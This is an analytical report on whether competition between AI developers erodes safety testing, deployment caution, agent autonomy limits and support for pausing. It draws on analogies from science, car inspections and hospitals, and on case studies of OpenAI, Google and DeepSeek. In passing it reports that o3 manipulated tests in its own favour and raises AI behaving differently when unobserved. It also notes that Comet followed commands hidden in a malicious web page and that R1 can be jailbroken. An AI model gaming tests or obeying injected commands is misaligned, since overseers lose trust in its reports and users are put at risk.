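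After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns and found that the rival's previous move was the best predictor of a player's choice. In their fullest analysis, among players who had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe (coefficient 0.607). For a player with an otherwise even chance of choosing Unsafe, that raises the probability to about 65 percent. The effect was weaker in the type of analysis they had preregistered, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout. There the odds were about 1.3 times as high, just short of the usual standard of significance.

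The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, each step a player is ahead lowers their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only when both players have just played Safe. This result is no longer statistically significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. For players who have just played Unsafe, being ahead slightly raises the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

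The rules also favour risk-taking by whoever is behind. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, so one who expects to lose can collect the extra 1.4 points without worrying about one. An AI developer in second place can still suffer a setback, and its system could also harm other people.

The experiment cannot show how less competition would affect behavior, because every participant had one rival and the same prize. The researchers also warn that their results are associations, since each player's moves depend on everything both players have done so far. Still, if developers respond to each other as these players seem to have done, one company's decision to cut testing could lead its rivals to cut theirs, even if the number of rivals and the value of coming first did not change.

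### Rushing to publish proteins

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Taking longer generally produces a better structure. The field is unusually easy to study because the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, includes a score for how well each structure fits the experimental data.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these scores to test whether competition lowers quality. For proteins whose structure nobody had deposited before, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each result, using only facts known before the work began. Proteins with high predicted citations attract more rivals. Among 16,215 structures from ordinary university and company laboratories, they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Proteins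 at the 90th percentile were about 60 percent more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the distance from the middle of the field to the bottom quarter.

Important proteins might be harder to work on. Allowing for their size and complexity reduces the estimated effect on quality by only about a tenth, but these measures may not capture every difficulty. So Hill and Stein also looked at 4,219 structures from publicly funded consortia whose job was to map as many proteins as possible. These groups had less reason to race, since a published paper accompanied only 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent at ordinary laboratories. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the consortia's quality should have fallen just as steeply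 on promising proteins. It fell by about 0.26 standard deviations, and the consortia spent more time on promising proteins than on others. Hill and Stein attribute the gap between the two groups, about 0.4 standard deviations of quality and four months of work, to competition.

That estimate assumes that promising proteins were harder to the same degree for both groups. This may not hold exactly, because the consortia tended to work on smaller and less studied proteins. A survey experiment by Hill and Stein avoids this problem by randomly varying how much competition researchers believed a project faced. Researchers who believed that the competition was intense worked faster and did fewer quality checks. Survey answers are weaker evidence than observed work, but here deliberately varying one pressure affected both speed and checking. These two effects correspond fairly closely to earlier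 deployment and thinner safety testing. Nothing in the study corresponds to building more autonomous agents or refusing to pause.

The prize didn't have to be enormous to have this effect. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lost a race received less attention but were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Much of the damage was also reversible, because later teams usually produced better structures, at an estimated total cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. AI developers can often fix a faulty product after release too, but they couldn't redo the work after a catastrophe.

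### Lenient car inspections

Competition can also lower standards when nobody is racing to finish first. New York requires regular emissions tests for cars. Licensed private garages carry out the tests at a price the state sets. They earn far more from repairs than from tests, so they want drivers to come back. A driver whose car fails is 11 percent less likely to return the following year.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a facility's pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Because 7 percent of cars fail, this means that slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed passed instead. The first rival probably has about three times as large an effect. Even a small increase in leniency can do real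 damage, because the dirtiest 5 percent of cars produce half of all car emissions.

Garages may cluster in areas where cars differ, and Bennett and colleagues say that they cannot prove causation. But several of their comparisons point to competition:

- Having more neighbours didn't raise pass rates at facilities that tested only their own fleets, such as police cars, and so had no customers to lose.
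- Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for cars from 2000 or earlier and had almost no effect for newer ones. Mechanics can erase a car's stored fault codes before a test, and the rules made this trick easier with older cars.
- Garages in their first year responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

These garages are inspectors, so they resemble AI auditors more than AI developers. If a developer can choose among competing auditors, it can look for a lenient one, as some drivers do. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar case in finance. Companies pay for their own bond ratings, and those ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. But the result for newer cars suggests that competition does little harm when a test is hard to manipulate.

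### Better care in English hospitals

Competition between English hospitals, by contrast, saved lives without raising costs, according to *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013). From 2006, the government gave patients more choice over where to have treatment, while hospitals received a fixed price for it. The economists compared changes in areas where patients had many alternatives with changes in areas where they had few.

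Prices were fixed for both the hospitals and the garages, so they had to compete by offering something other than a lower price. Patients want to survive, so hospitals had a reason to provide better care. Garages, however, had a reason to pass cars that should have failed, because drivers want their cars to pass and most of the harm from the exhaust falls on other people.

### Which case does frontier AI resemble?

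Competition seems to raise or lower standards depending on what buyers can see, who suffers when quality is poor, and how much coming first is worth.

| Setting | What people can see | Who bears most of the harm | Reward for coming first | Standards under competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein research | Quality scores in a public archive | Later researchers | More attention | Lower |
| Car inspections | Whether the car passed | The public | None | Lower |
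| English hospitals | Some signs of good care | The patient | None | Higher |

Competition can lower quality even when people can see it. Other scientists could check the quality scores of a protein structure, but teams still rushed because credit depended heavily on being first. Drivers could see exactly what they were getting, but it wasn't what the public needed.

Buyers of frontier AI can see some kinds of quality much better than others. A company that uses an AI agent soon notices if the agent makes mistakes in invoices or keeps crashing, and the company suffers much of the harm itself. Here AI resembles the hospitals, and competition should push developers to improve. The same company can't easily tell how thoroughly the developer tested for rare failures, or whether the system would behave differently if it detected that nobody was watching. If such a failure caused a catastrophe,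 most of the victims would be people who never bought the product. In this respect AI is closer to the car inspections, although drivers at least know they are getting a lenient test.

Competition could therefore make AI products more reliable in everyday use while weakening protection against the worst outcomes. Customers would see the improvement and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the product was safer overall.

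Frontier AI is more like protein research than hospital care in how it rewards speed. A developer that releases a new capability first can gain customers and investment. The protein results suggest that even a limited advantage from being first is enough to make people cut corners. If a developer believes that the first company to automate AI research will gain a lasting lead, it sees a far larger prize than any in these studies, and we can't tell from them how much more it would rush.

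In Thanassoulis's (2022) model, a market with many small competing firms can avoid misconduct if the firms respond to new rivals by specialising in a niche. Frontier AI has a few large companies, so the model doesn't apply directly, but a developer might try to specialise in customers who will pay for caution. That only works if those customers can tell a cautious developer from one that merely claims to be. Independent test results could help, provided developers can't choose the most lenient tester.

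## Have AI developers' choices worsened together as competition rose?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, Google already had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, which it had mostly kept internal. ChatGPT's success changed Google's approach within weeks. Because the change was so sudden, this is the best early case for studying how a new rival affects a developer's caution.

Google's managers declared a "code red", and chief executive Sundar Pichai moved teams onto new AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT as teams reassigned*. Search Engine Journal notes that some of the reassigned staff came from Trust and Safety. The New York Times saw a company presentation about a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve AI more quickly. Product teams would also find ways to review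 their own work, and Google would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted in a release. Managers told staff on Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, to work at "Bard speed". Lawyers could start and finish reviewing a new feature in one day, according to Victor in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*.

It is less clear how much earlier Bard came out as a result. In remarks quoted by Fortune, Pichai later said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He added that the chatbot still had a lot of issues at the time. But Bard opened to the public in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT, so he may have meant that Google would have launched around then anyway. There is better evidence that Google hurried its reviews than that it launched Bard earlier.

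Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, trailed Google in web search. It unveiled a chatbot for its Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, a day after Google announced Bard, and chief executive Satya Nadella said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". The chatbot insulted and threatened users in long conversations, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. Microsoft had tested earlier versions of the chatbot before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT can at most have sped up the project.

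### Testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to look for dangers in new models. Its sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that OpenAI had allowed six months for testing GPT-4 in 2023, and linked the change to the company's race with Google, Meta and xAI. GPT-4's testers had found some worrying capabilities only after two months.

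METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do by themselves, supported part of this account. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had less time with OpenAI's o3 model than with the earlier o1, and that it expected more effort would have produced higher scores. A hurried test can therefore make a model look less capable than it is. Even in that limited time, METR noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour.

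OpenAI denied cutting corners. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, told the newspaper that automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, The Decoder reports. This explanation is plausible for some tests. The o3 system card, OpenAI's published report on the model's safety tests, describes using a program to judge whether the model's answers broke OpenAI's content rules. A program can check thousands of answers overnight, but it is less useful for finding a danger that nobody has thought of, which may be why GPT-4's testers needed months.

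Automation also can't explain why a developer would leave a test out. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company wasn't fine-tuning its most advanced models (training the finished models further) to see how dangerous they could become if misused, for instance by someone who wants biological weapons. The Decoder points out that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model, included such a result only for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI answered that no standard requires these tests and that it publishes what it does.

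Competition would explain why OpenAI tested GPT-4 for longer than later models, since it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT set off the race. But GPT-4 was also a large advance with unfamiliar risks, and OpenAI had fewer tests ready to run, which could also explain the longer testing. A single long test isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. An o3 tester quoted by Outsource Accelerator gave another explanation, that OpenAI wanted to release the model faster because there was more demand for it. A company without rivals would also want to start earning sooner, although it would lose less by waiting.

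In the safety framework it revised that same month, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective. OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*), which competition doesn't obviously explain.

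Other developers also released models without system cards, or published the cards late, in the same period. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a first model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card only in August. A company may have done the tests and been slow to write them up, but outsiders couldn't check that until it published the results.

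Some pages claim, much more precisely, that RAND, an American research institute, found that competition had shortened safety evaluations by 40 to 60 percent since ChatGPT's launch. One of them, Longterm Wiki's *AI Development Racing Dynamics*, also gives figures in weeks. These pages appear to cite RAND (2019), a study for the US Army of ways to "extend" Russia. It came out more than three years before ChatGPT, so neither the percentages nor the figures in weeks should count as evidence.

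Some kinds of testing have grown as competition has increased. The British government's AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, and twelve had done so by the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. OpenAI says it has given outside testers early versions of its models, some with fewer safeguards, and has let several groups read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

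The latest grades are poor but don't show a simple decline. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3, 2026. No company got more than a C+ for risk assessment, and four failed. OpenAI led that category because the reviewers thought it had a broader set of tests and more varied outside testers, so it may have been testing for more dangers while spending less time on each model. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. The French developer Mistral, which came last, objected that the approach penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt.

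### Deployment

OpenAI's major releases have come closer together:

| Model | Release | Days since the previous model listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 426 |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 122 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | 216 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 113 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 12, 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | 29 |

The pattern depends partly on which models the table includes. Adding GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, would split the longest gap into 237 and 189 days. The releases also got smaller, since GPT-5.1 was a revision of GPT-5. A developer that ships several small updates instead of one big one has shorter gaps between releases but may not be taking more risk. The time between finishing a model and releasing it would be a better measure, but companies rarely publish it.

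The shortest gap in the table followed a clear competitive shock, Google's release of Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. On December 1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". According to Fortune (2025), his memo promised a new reasoning model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in internal evaluations. GPT-5.2 came out ten days after the memo. Training a frontier model takes longer than that, so Gemini 3 can have affected only the last stretch of the work. Fortune also notes that OpenAI was spending cash quickly and counting on raising another $100 billion. Investors who expect growth would have pushed for quick releases even if Google had not released a new model.

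Developers don't always release the models they have built. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, at least for a while, even though it had close rivals. In April 2026, it revealed that the unreleased model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### Autonomy

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as they stood on December 31, 2025. Developers launched 24 of them, or gave them major new agent features, in 2024 or 2025. A list of products in use at the end of 2025 will lean towards recent ones, but Staufer and colleagues also found that new agents meeting their criteria were appearing at an increasing rate.

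The autonomy ratings ran from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the agent runs by itself and the user only watches. Ordinary chat assistants rated between L1 and L3. Agents that operate a web browser reached L4 or L5, and two of the five, including Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to step in once a task had begun. In 2025 security researchers found that Comet could follow commands hidden in the text of a malicious web page. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before it completes a purchase. These products were on sale at the same time, so competition didn't push every developer to the same level of autonomy.

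Little safety information was public. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, 240 items in total, and found nothing for 135 of them. They found no sign of testing by outsiders for 23 agents. They considered 13 agents to have frontier levels of autonomy, but the developers of only four of these had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*. An agent combines a model with tools and memory, so a test of the model alone can miss what the combination does.

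The frontier developers had the best record, which suggests that the frontier race isn't the main reason for the gaps. All four agents with published evaluations came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories. The smaller companies that build agents on other firms' models also compete hard, for customers, and probably have fewer people to write safety reports. Staufer and colleagues didn't test any agents themselves, so an empty entry may mean that a developer ran a test but didn't publish it. The index also doesn't show whether disclosure is getting worse, because only nine of its 45 categories of information were unchanged from the 2024 edition.

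Demand is a strong rival explanation for the growth of agents. In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey that Staufer and colleagues cite, 62 percent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. This fits Carlsmith's argument that people will build such systems mainly because they are useful.

Competition can even delay the release of AI agents. Hart (2025) reported in *OpenAI declares ‘code red’ as Google catches up in AI race* that Altman's "code red" memo postponed OpenAI's planned shopping and health agents so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The same competitive shock that delayed these more autonomous products also preceded a quick model release.

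### Resistance to pausing

Lobbying against binding rules is an indirect sign of resistance to pausing, because few proposed laws would make a developer stop. California's SB 1047 came fairly close. It would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Developers have taken quite different sides on this and later rules:

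| Rule | Supported or accepted | Opposed or sought to soften |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Elon Musk, the head of xAI; Anthropic said after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it |
| European Union code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed; xAI signed the safety chapter | Meta refused to sign |
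| SB 53, California, 2025, on publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents | Anthropic endorsed it | OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead |

The European code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the binding AI Act.

Competition gives a developer reasons both to support and to oppose such rules. A rule that binds every developer slows rivals too, so a company that wants to be careful should welcome it. But a California law may not slow a Chinese rival. OpenAI made a similar argument in March 2025, when it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws, partly on the grounds that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

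Developers may also oppose a rule because they think it is badly designed. OpenAI argued that Congress, rather than individual states, should regulate frontier AI, and Meta feared that SB 1047 would discourage companies from publishing their models openly. Both objections would make sense without a race, and companies tend to dislike regulation even in industries where nobody is racing.

A company's lobbying is a poor guide to its other choices, because a developer can favour a rule for everyone while doing little voluntarily. Musk supported SB 1047, but by the July 2026 safety index his company xAI had fallen from fourth place to seventh, with a failing grade overall.

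By the summer of 2026, more people at the leading developers were asking for a way to slow down together. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework that could slow development, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. According to Axios, the signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Over the same period, four leading developers weakened earlier promises to pause by themselves. Competition explains this combination fairly well, because a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, which a joint pause would prevent. Still, the petition is a statement of what insiders believe, and companies find it easier to endorse a hypothetical framework than a law that is about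 to pass.

### Which choices moved together?

The clearest early case is Google, which sped up both safety review and release within months of ChatGPT's launch. General-purpose agents were hardly a product yet, so this case provides no evidence about autonomy.

More of the choices worsened together in the first half of 2025. OpenAI shortened its tests, made its safeguards partly conditional on its rivals' behaviour and released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and companies released many agents. Competition was also rising, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong and cheap model in January and OpenAI's American rivals were catching up. But some of these changes are the same decision counted twice, since OpenAI shortened its tests partly to release models sooner.

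A technical advance could also have produced some of these changes. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason through a problem before answering. Such models are better at long tasks, which makes agents more useful. Developers can also improve them with further training instead of building a new model from scratch, which allows faster releases. The new technique doesn't explain late system cards or missing fine-tuning tests, so competition is a more convincing explanation for those.

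After Gemini 3 came out, OpenAI became bolder with its releases but less bold with its agents. An analyst who looked only at release dates would have wrongly concluded that competition had made OpenAI bolder in both.

When companies are compared with each other, those that are careful in one respect seem to be careful in others. In the July 2026 index, the grades for risk assessment and for safety frameworks have a correlation of about 0.95 across the nine companies, with letter grades converted to standard grade points. Those two categories roughly correspond to testing and to rules about when to stop. The same reviewers graded both, so their general impression of a company may have inflated the figure. The highest grades belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which are also the closest rivals at the frontier. Competition may have made each of them less careful than it used to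 be, but it can't explain why they are more careful than xAI or DeepSeek. Larger safety teams, closer public scrutiny or a different attitude among their leaders are more likely reasons.

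## What did DeepSeek's R1 release in January 2025 change?

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like OpenAI's o1, and let anyone download it. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had before in American stock market history. R1 was a shock with an exact date, so it is a fairly good test of whether a new rival makes developers and governments less careful than they had planned to be.

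### What R1 could do and what it cost

The paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the model with OpenAI's o1:

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Codeforces (rating) | Programming contests | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
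| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and came close to it in programming contests, but it was clearly behind in factual knowledge and couldn't use tools such as a search engine. DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's own reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so the two companies didn't test under identical conditions. o1 was also no longer OpenAI's best model, since the company had shown o3 in December 2024.

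The widely reported cost of about $6 million was for training V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This figure excludes all earlier research and trial runs. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000, excluding preparatory experiments on a smaller model. DeepSeek disclosed that amount only in September 2025.

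The GPU-hour figure itself is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the model's size and training data that training V3 should have taken about 2.5 million GPU hours, and concludes that the known relationship between computing power and training still held for DeepSeek.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that V3's low cost mostly continued an existing trend. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, that the cost of a given level of quality was falling roughly fourfold a year (ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*). He put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at "a few $10M's" (quoted in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*). He also thought DeepSeek had nearly matched American models that were seven to ten months old (Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says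 DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*). If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, say, the trend would bring the cost of an equivalent model down to between $9 million and $13 million over that time. Amodei runs a competitor and had reason to play DeepSeek down, but on these numbers V3 was cheap but not extraordinarily so.

### A sudden change in perception

Nvidia's stock fell 17 percent on January 27, and the company lost $589 billion in value, more than twice the previous record, The Edge Singapore reports. The Nasdaq composite fell 3.1 percent, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which depends less on technology, rose 0.7 percent, according to Lincoln Daily News' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025* (2025).

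By then R1 had been out for a week and V3's cost had been public for a month. DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's App Store over the weekend, but the technology had not changed. The gap between Chinese and American models had narrowed gradually during 2024, but within a few days people came to see it as closed. Amodei thought people were "way overreacting", although he agreed that a Chinese company might now be joining the handful able to train frontier models.

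The fall in share prices is weak evidence that the race had intensified. Investors seem to have feared that developers would need fewer chips, but a more intense race would normally lead developers to buy more.

### What the American companies did

That Monday night, Altman called R1 impressive and wrote "we will pull up some releases", according to The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*. This was a direct statement that a rival was leading OpenAI to deploy sooner. He also said that OpenAI would mostly continue with its research roadmap, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*.

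The launches that followed fit the second statement better than the first. OpenAI had said in December that it was aiming to release o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at the end of January. It did so on January 31, so R1 can't explain the date. BGR guessed that Altman was referring to o3, which didn't come out until April 16.

On February 2 OpenAI launched Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for many minutes and writes a report. It published the system card more than three weeks later, on February 25. In this case greater autonomy, an early launch and late safety information did occur together, just after a competitive shock. OpenAI can't have built the agent in the six days after Altman's post, though it may have launched it sooner than planned. The company was clearly moving towards agents already, since it had released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on January 23,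 before the markets reacted to R1.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's tests of o3 were short. These tests also came after R1, but no published schedule shows how long OpenAI would have tested o3 if DeepSeek had not released R1.

R1 probably had more influence on OpenAI's attitude to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On January 31 Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source, and in August the company released its first open-weight language models since 2019. They were the OpenAI product that most resembled an answer to DeepSeek, but Altman had postponed them in July for extra safety tests. OpenAI also trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see how much damage a malicious user could do, which was the kind of test Adler had accused it of skipping. If such tests miss something,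 however, a company can't recall an open-weight model.

Anthropic's most visible response was a political essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 29, 2025), in which Amodei argued that R1 made limits on selling advanced chips to China even more important. He had already argued for those limits in a newspaper article a few weeks earlier, and R1 gave him another reason for them. He also thought many claims about the threat to American leadership were greatly overstated.

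### What the US government did

Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) reports that President Trump called R1 a "positive development" and "a wakeup call for our industries". His administration had already chosen its direction on AI. On January 20, the day R1 came out, he revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, and three days later he ordered his staff to write an action plan for American dominance in AI.

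At a summit in Paris on February 11, Vice President JD Vance said, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The speech clearly shows resistance to slowing down, but it is poor evidence that R1 caused that resistance. The French government had planned the summit long before R1's release, and the speech was in line with the policy of the administration's first week.

The plan, titled *Winning the Race*, came out on July 23. It called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centers, and leading American open-weight models. DeepSeek's influence seems most likely in the last of these. But the plan also called for more government testing of frontier models for national security risks, and more research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

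R1 had a clearer effect on the arguments people used against regulation. When OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws that March, it cited DeepSeek as evidence that the American lead was small and shrinking. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The same estimate could support a short pause, since a country six months ahead could stop for one month and still lead. Sacks's conclusion assumes that the leader gains a very large prize and that the lead is easy to lose.

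### Chip controls as a way of competing

Export controls are meant to slow a rival. In Armstrong's model with full information, the leader takes more precautions when its lead is wider, so controls that widen the American lead could in principle make American developers safer. But controls don't reduce the prize for winning, and a leader may use the extra time to get further ahead.

R1 left experts divided about whether US export controls on chips worked. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek's account gives this some support. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China with slower connections between chips, to satisfy earlier American rules, and DeepSeek wrote software that avoided most of the resulting delay by moving data while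 the chips were calculating. But American companies can copy published techniques and run them on many more chips. Amodei therefore wanted tighter controls, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called for smarter ones.

The US then both tightened and loosened its limits on chip exports. Biden's government had announced worldwide limits a week before R1, and Trump's government cancelled them in May. It also restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, allowed them again in July, and approved sales of the much stronger H200 in December. Fear of losing to China can't explain all of these decisions, since Nvidia's sales mattered too.

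By November 2026 the Commerce Department had tightened the rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, reportedly delayed its releases because it had fewer chips. The controls may have delayed a competitor's deployment, but a company that waits for chips isn't necessarily using the time to test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asks democratic countries to pace AI development while maintaining limits on chip exports.

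### What DeepSeek and Chinese officials did

R1 was partly a response to an American release, ChatGPT. A source quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars. ChatGPT's launch convinced DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet. If that is right, ChatGPT made Google hurry and also created a rival that would later put pressure on OpenAI.

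DeepSeek released R1 in January without a safety evaluation. It added one in September, when *Nature* published a revised, peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. There, DeepSeek rates the model's own safety as moderate, comparable to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when a separate risk control system is running. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without that system. DeepSeek also warns that users can trick R1 into giving instructions for making explosives, and that further training can remove its protections. These are serious weaknesses, but there is no sign that the American reaction caused them, because DeepSeek released the model first.

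DeepSeek also did not rush to release a successor. It updated R1 in May and in August released V3.1, which it described as a first step towards agents. The R1 paper had treated tool use as an obvious next step that would be easy to add, so competition is not needed to explain this increase in autonomy.

Chinese leaders embraced DeepSeek. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a meeting on the day R1 came out, and President Xi Jinping included him in a gathering of business leaders in February. In July, Li proposed an international organization for cooperation on AI. We can't tell from these events whether Beijing is racing towards general AI.

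Resistance to slowing down was easier to see in 2026. After Amodei called for pacing AI development that September, the state-run China Daily described his call as an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that a DeepSeek engineer rejected the idea because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep AI open and affordable. These reactions reflect distrust and commercial interest as well as rivalry between states.

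### How large is the gap now?

Estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI range from a few months to more than a year, largely because they measure different things. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects several, including those from the research group Epoch AI and the Washington think tank Institute for Progress.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
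| Epoch, open models | Best open-weight model and best model of any kind | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and American scores on dozens of tests | 6.5 months |
| Epoch, average | Chinese and American models by public release date | About 7 months |
| ChinaTalk | The same, plus the time American companies keep models private | About 9 months |
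| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese models after new limits on chips and copying | Up to 9 months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Chinese models in general | 6 to 12 months |
| Institute for Progress | Lead expected from computing power alone | About 13 months |

The lag for open-weight models can be shorter than the lag for Chinese models, since the best open-weight model may be American. Release dates understate the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models private for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. A general score can also hide differences between tasks. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models fall particularly short in cybersecurity.

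Estimates of the American lead based on computing power are the longest and least certain. The Institute for Progress equates a 16-fold American advantage with a 13-month lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, which would make a 16-fold advantage a lead of about 14 to 29 months. The essay points out that China could trail in models and still lead in applying them, for instance in factories, so no single number measures who is ahead.

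Chinese models are closer to American models than computing power alone would predict, partly because Chinese developers learn from American ones. One method is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation recovers about six and a half of the 13 months. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

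Because of this dependence, if American companies held back new models, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would probably slow down too. They would then need longer to catch up than the six or seven months Sacks assumes it would take if the United States stopped. ChinaTalk gives the example of a six-month delay in releases, which would deprive Chinese developers of roughly six months of new models to learn from and might leave the gap about the same.

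## What do safety teams' resources and departures show about product pressure?

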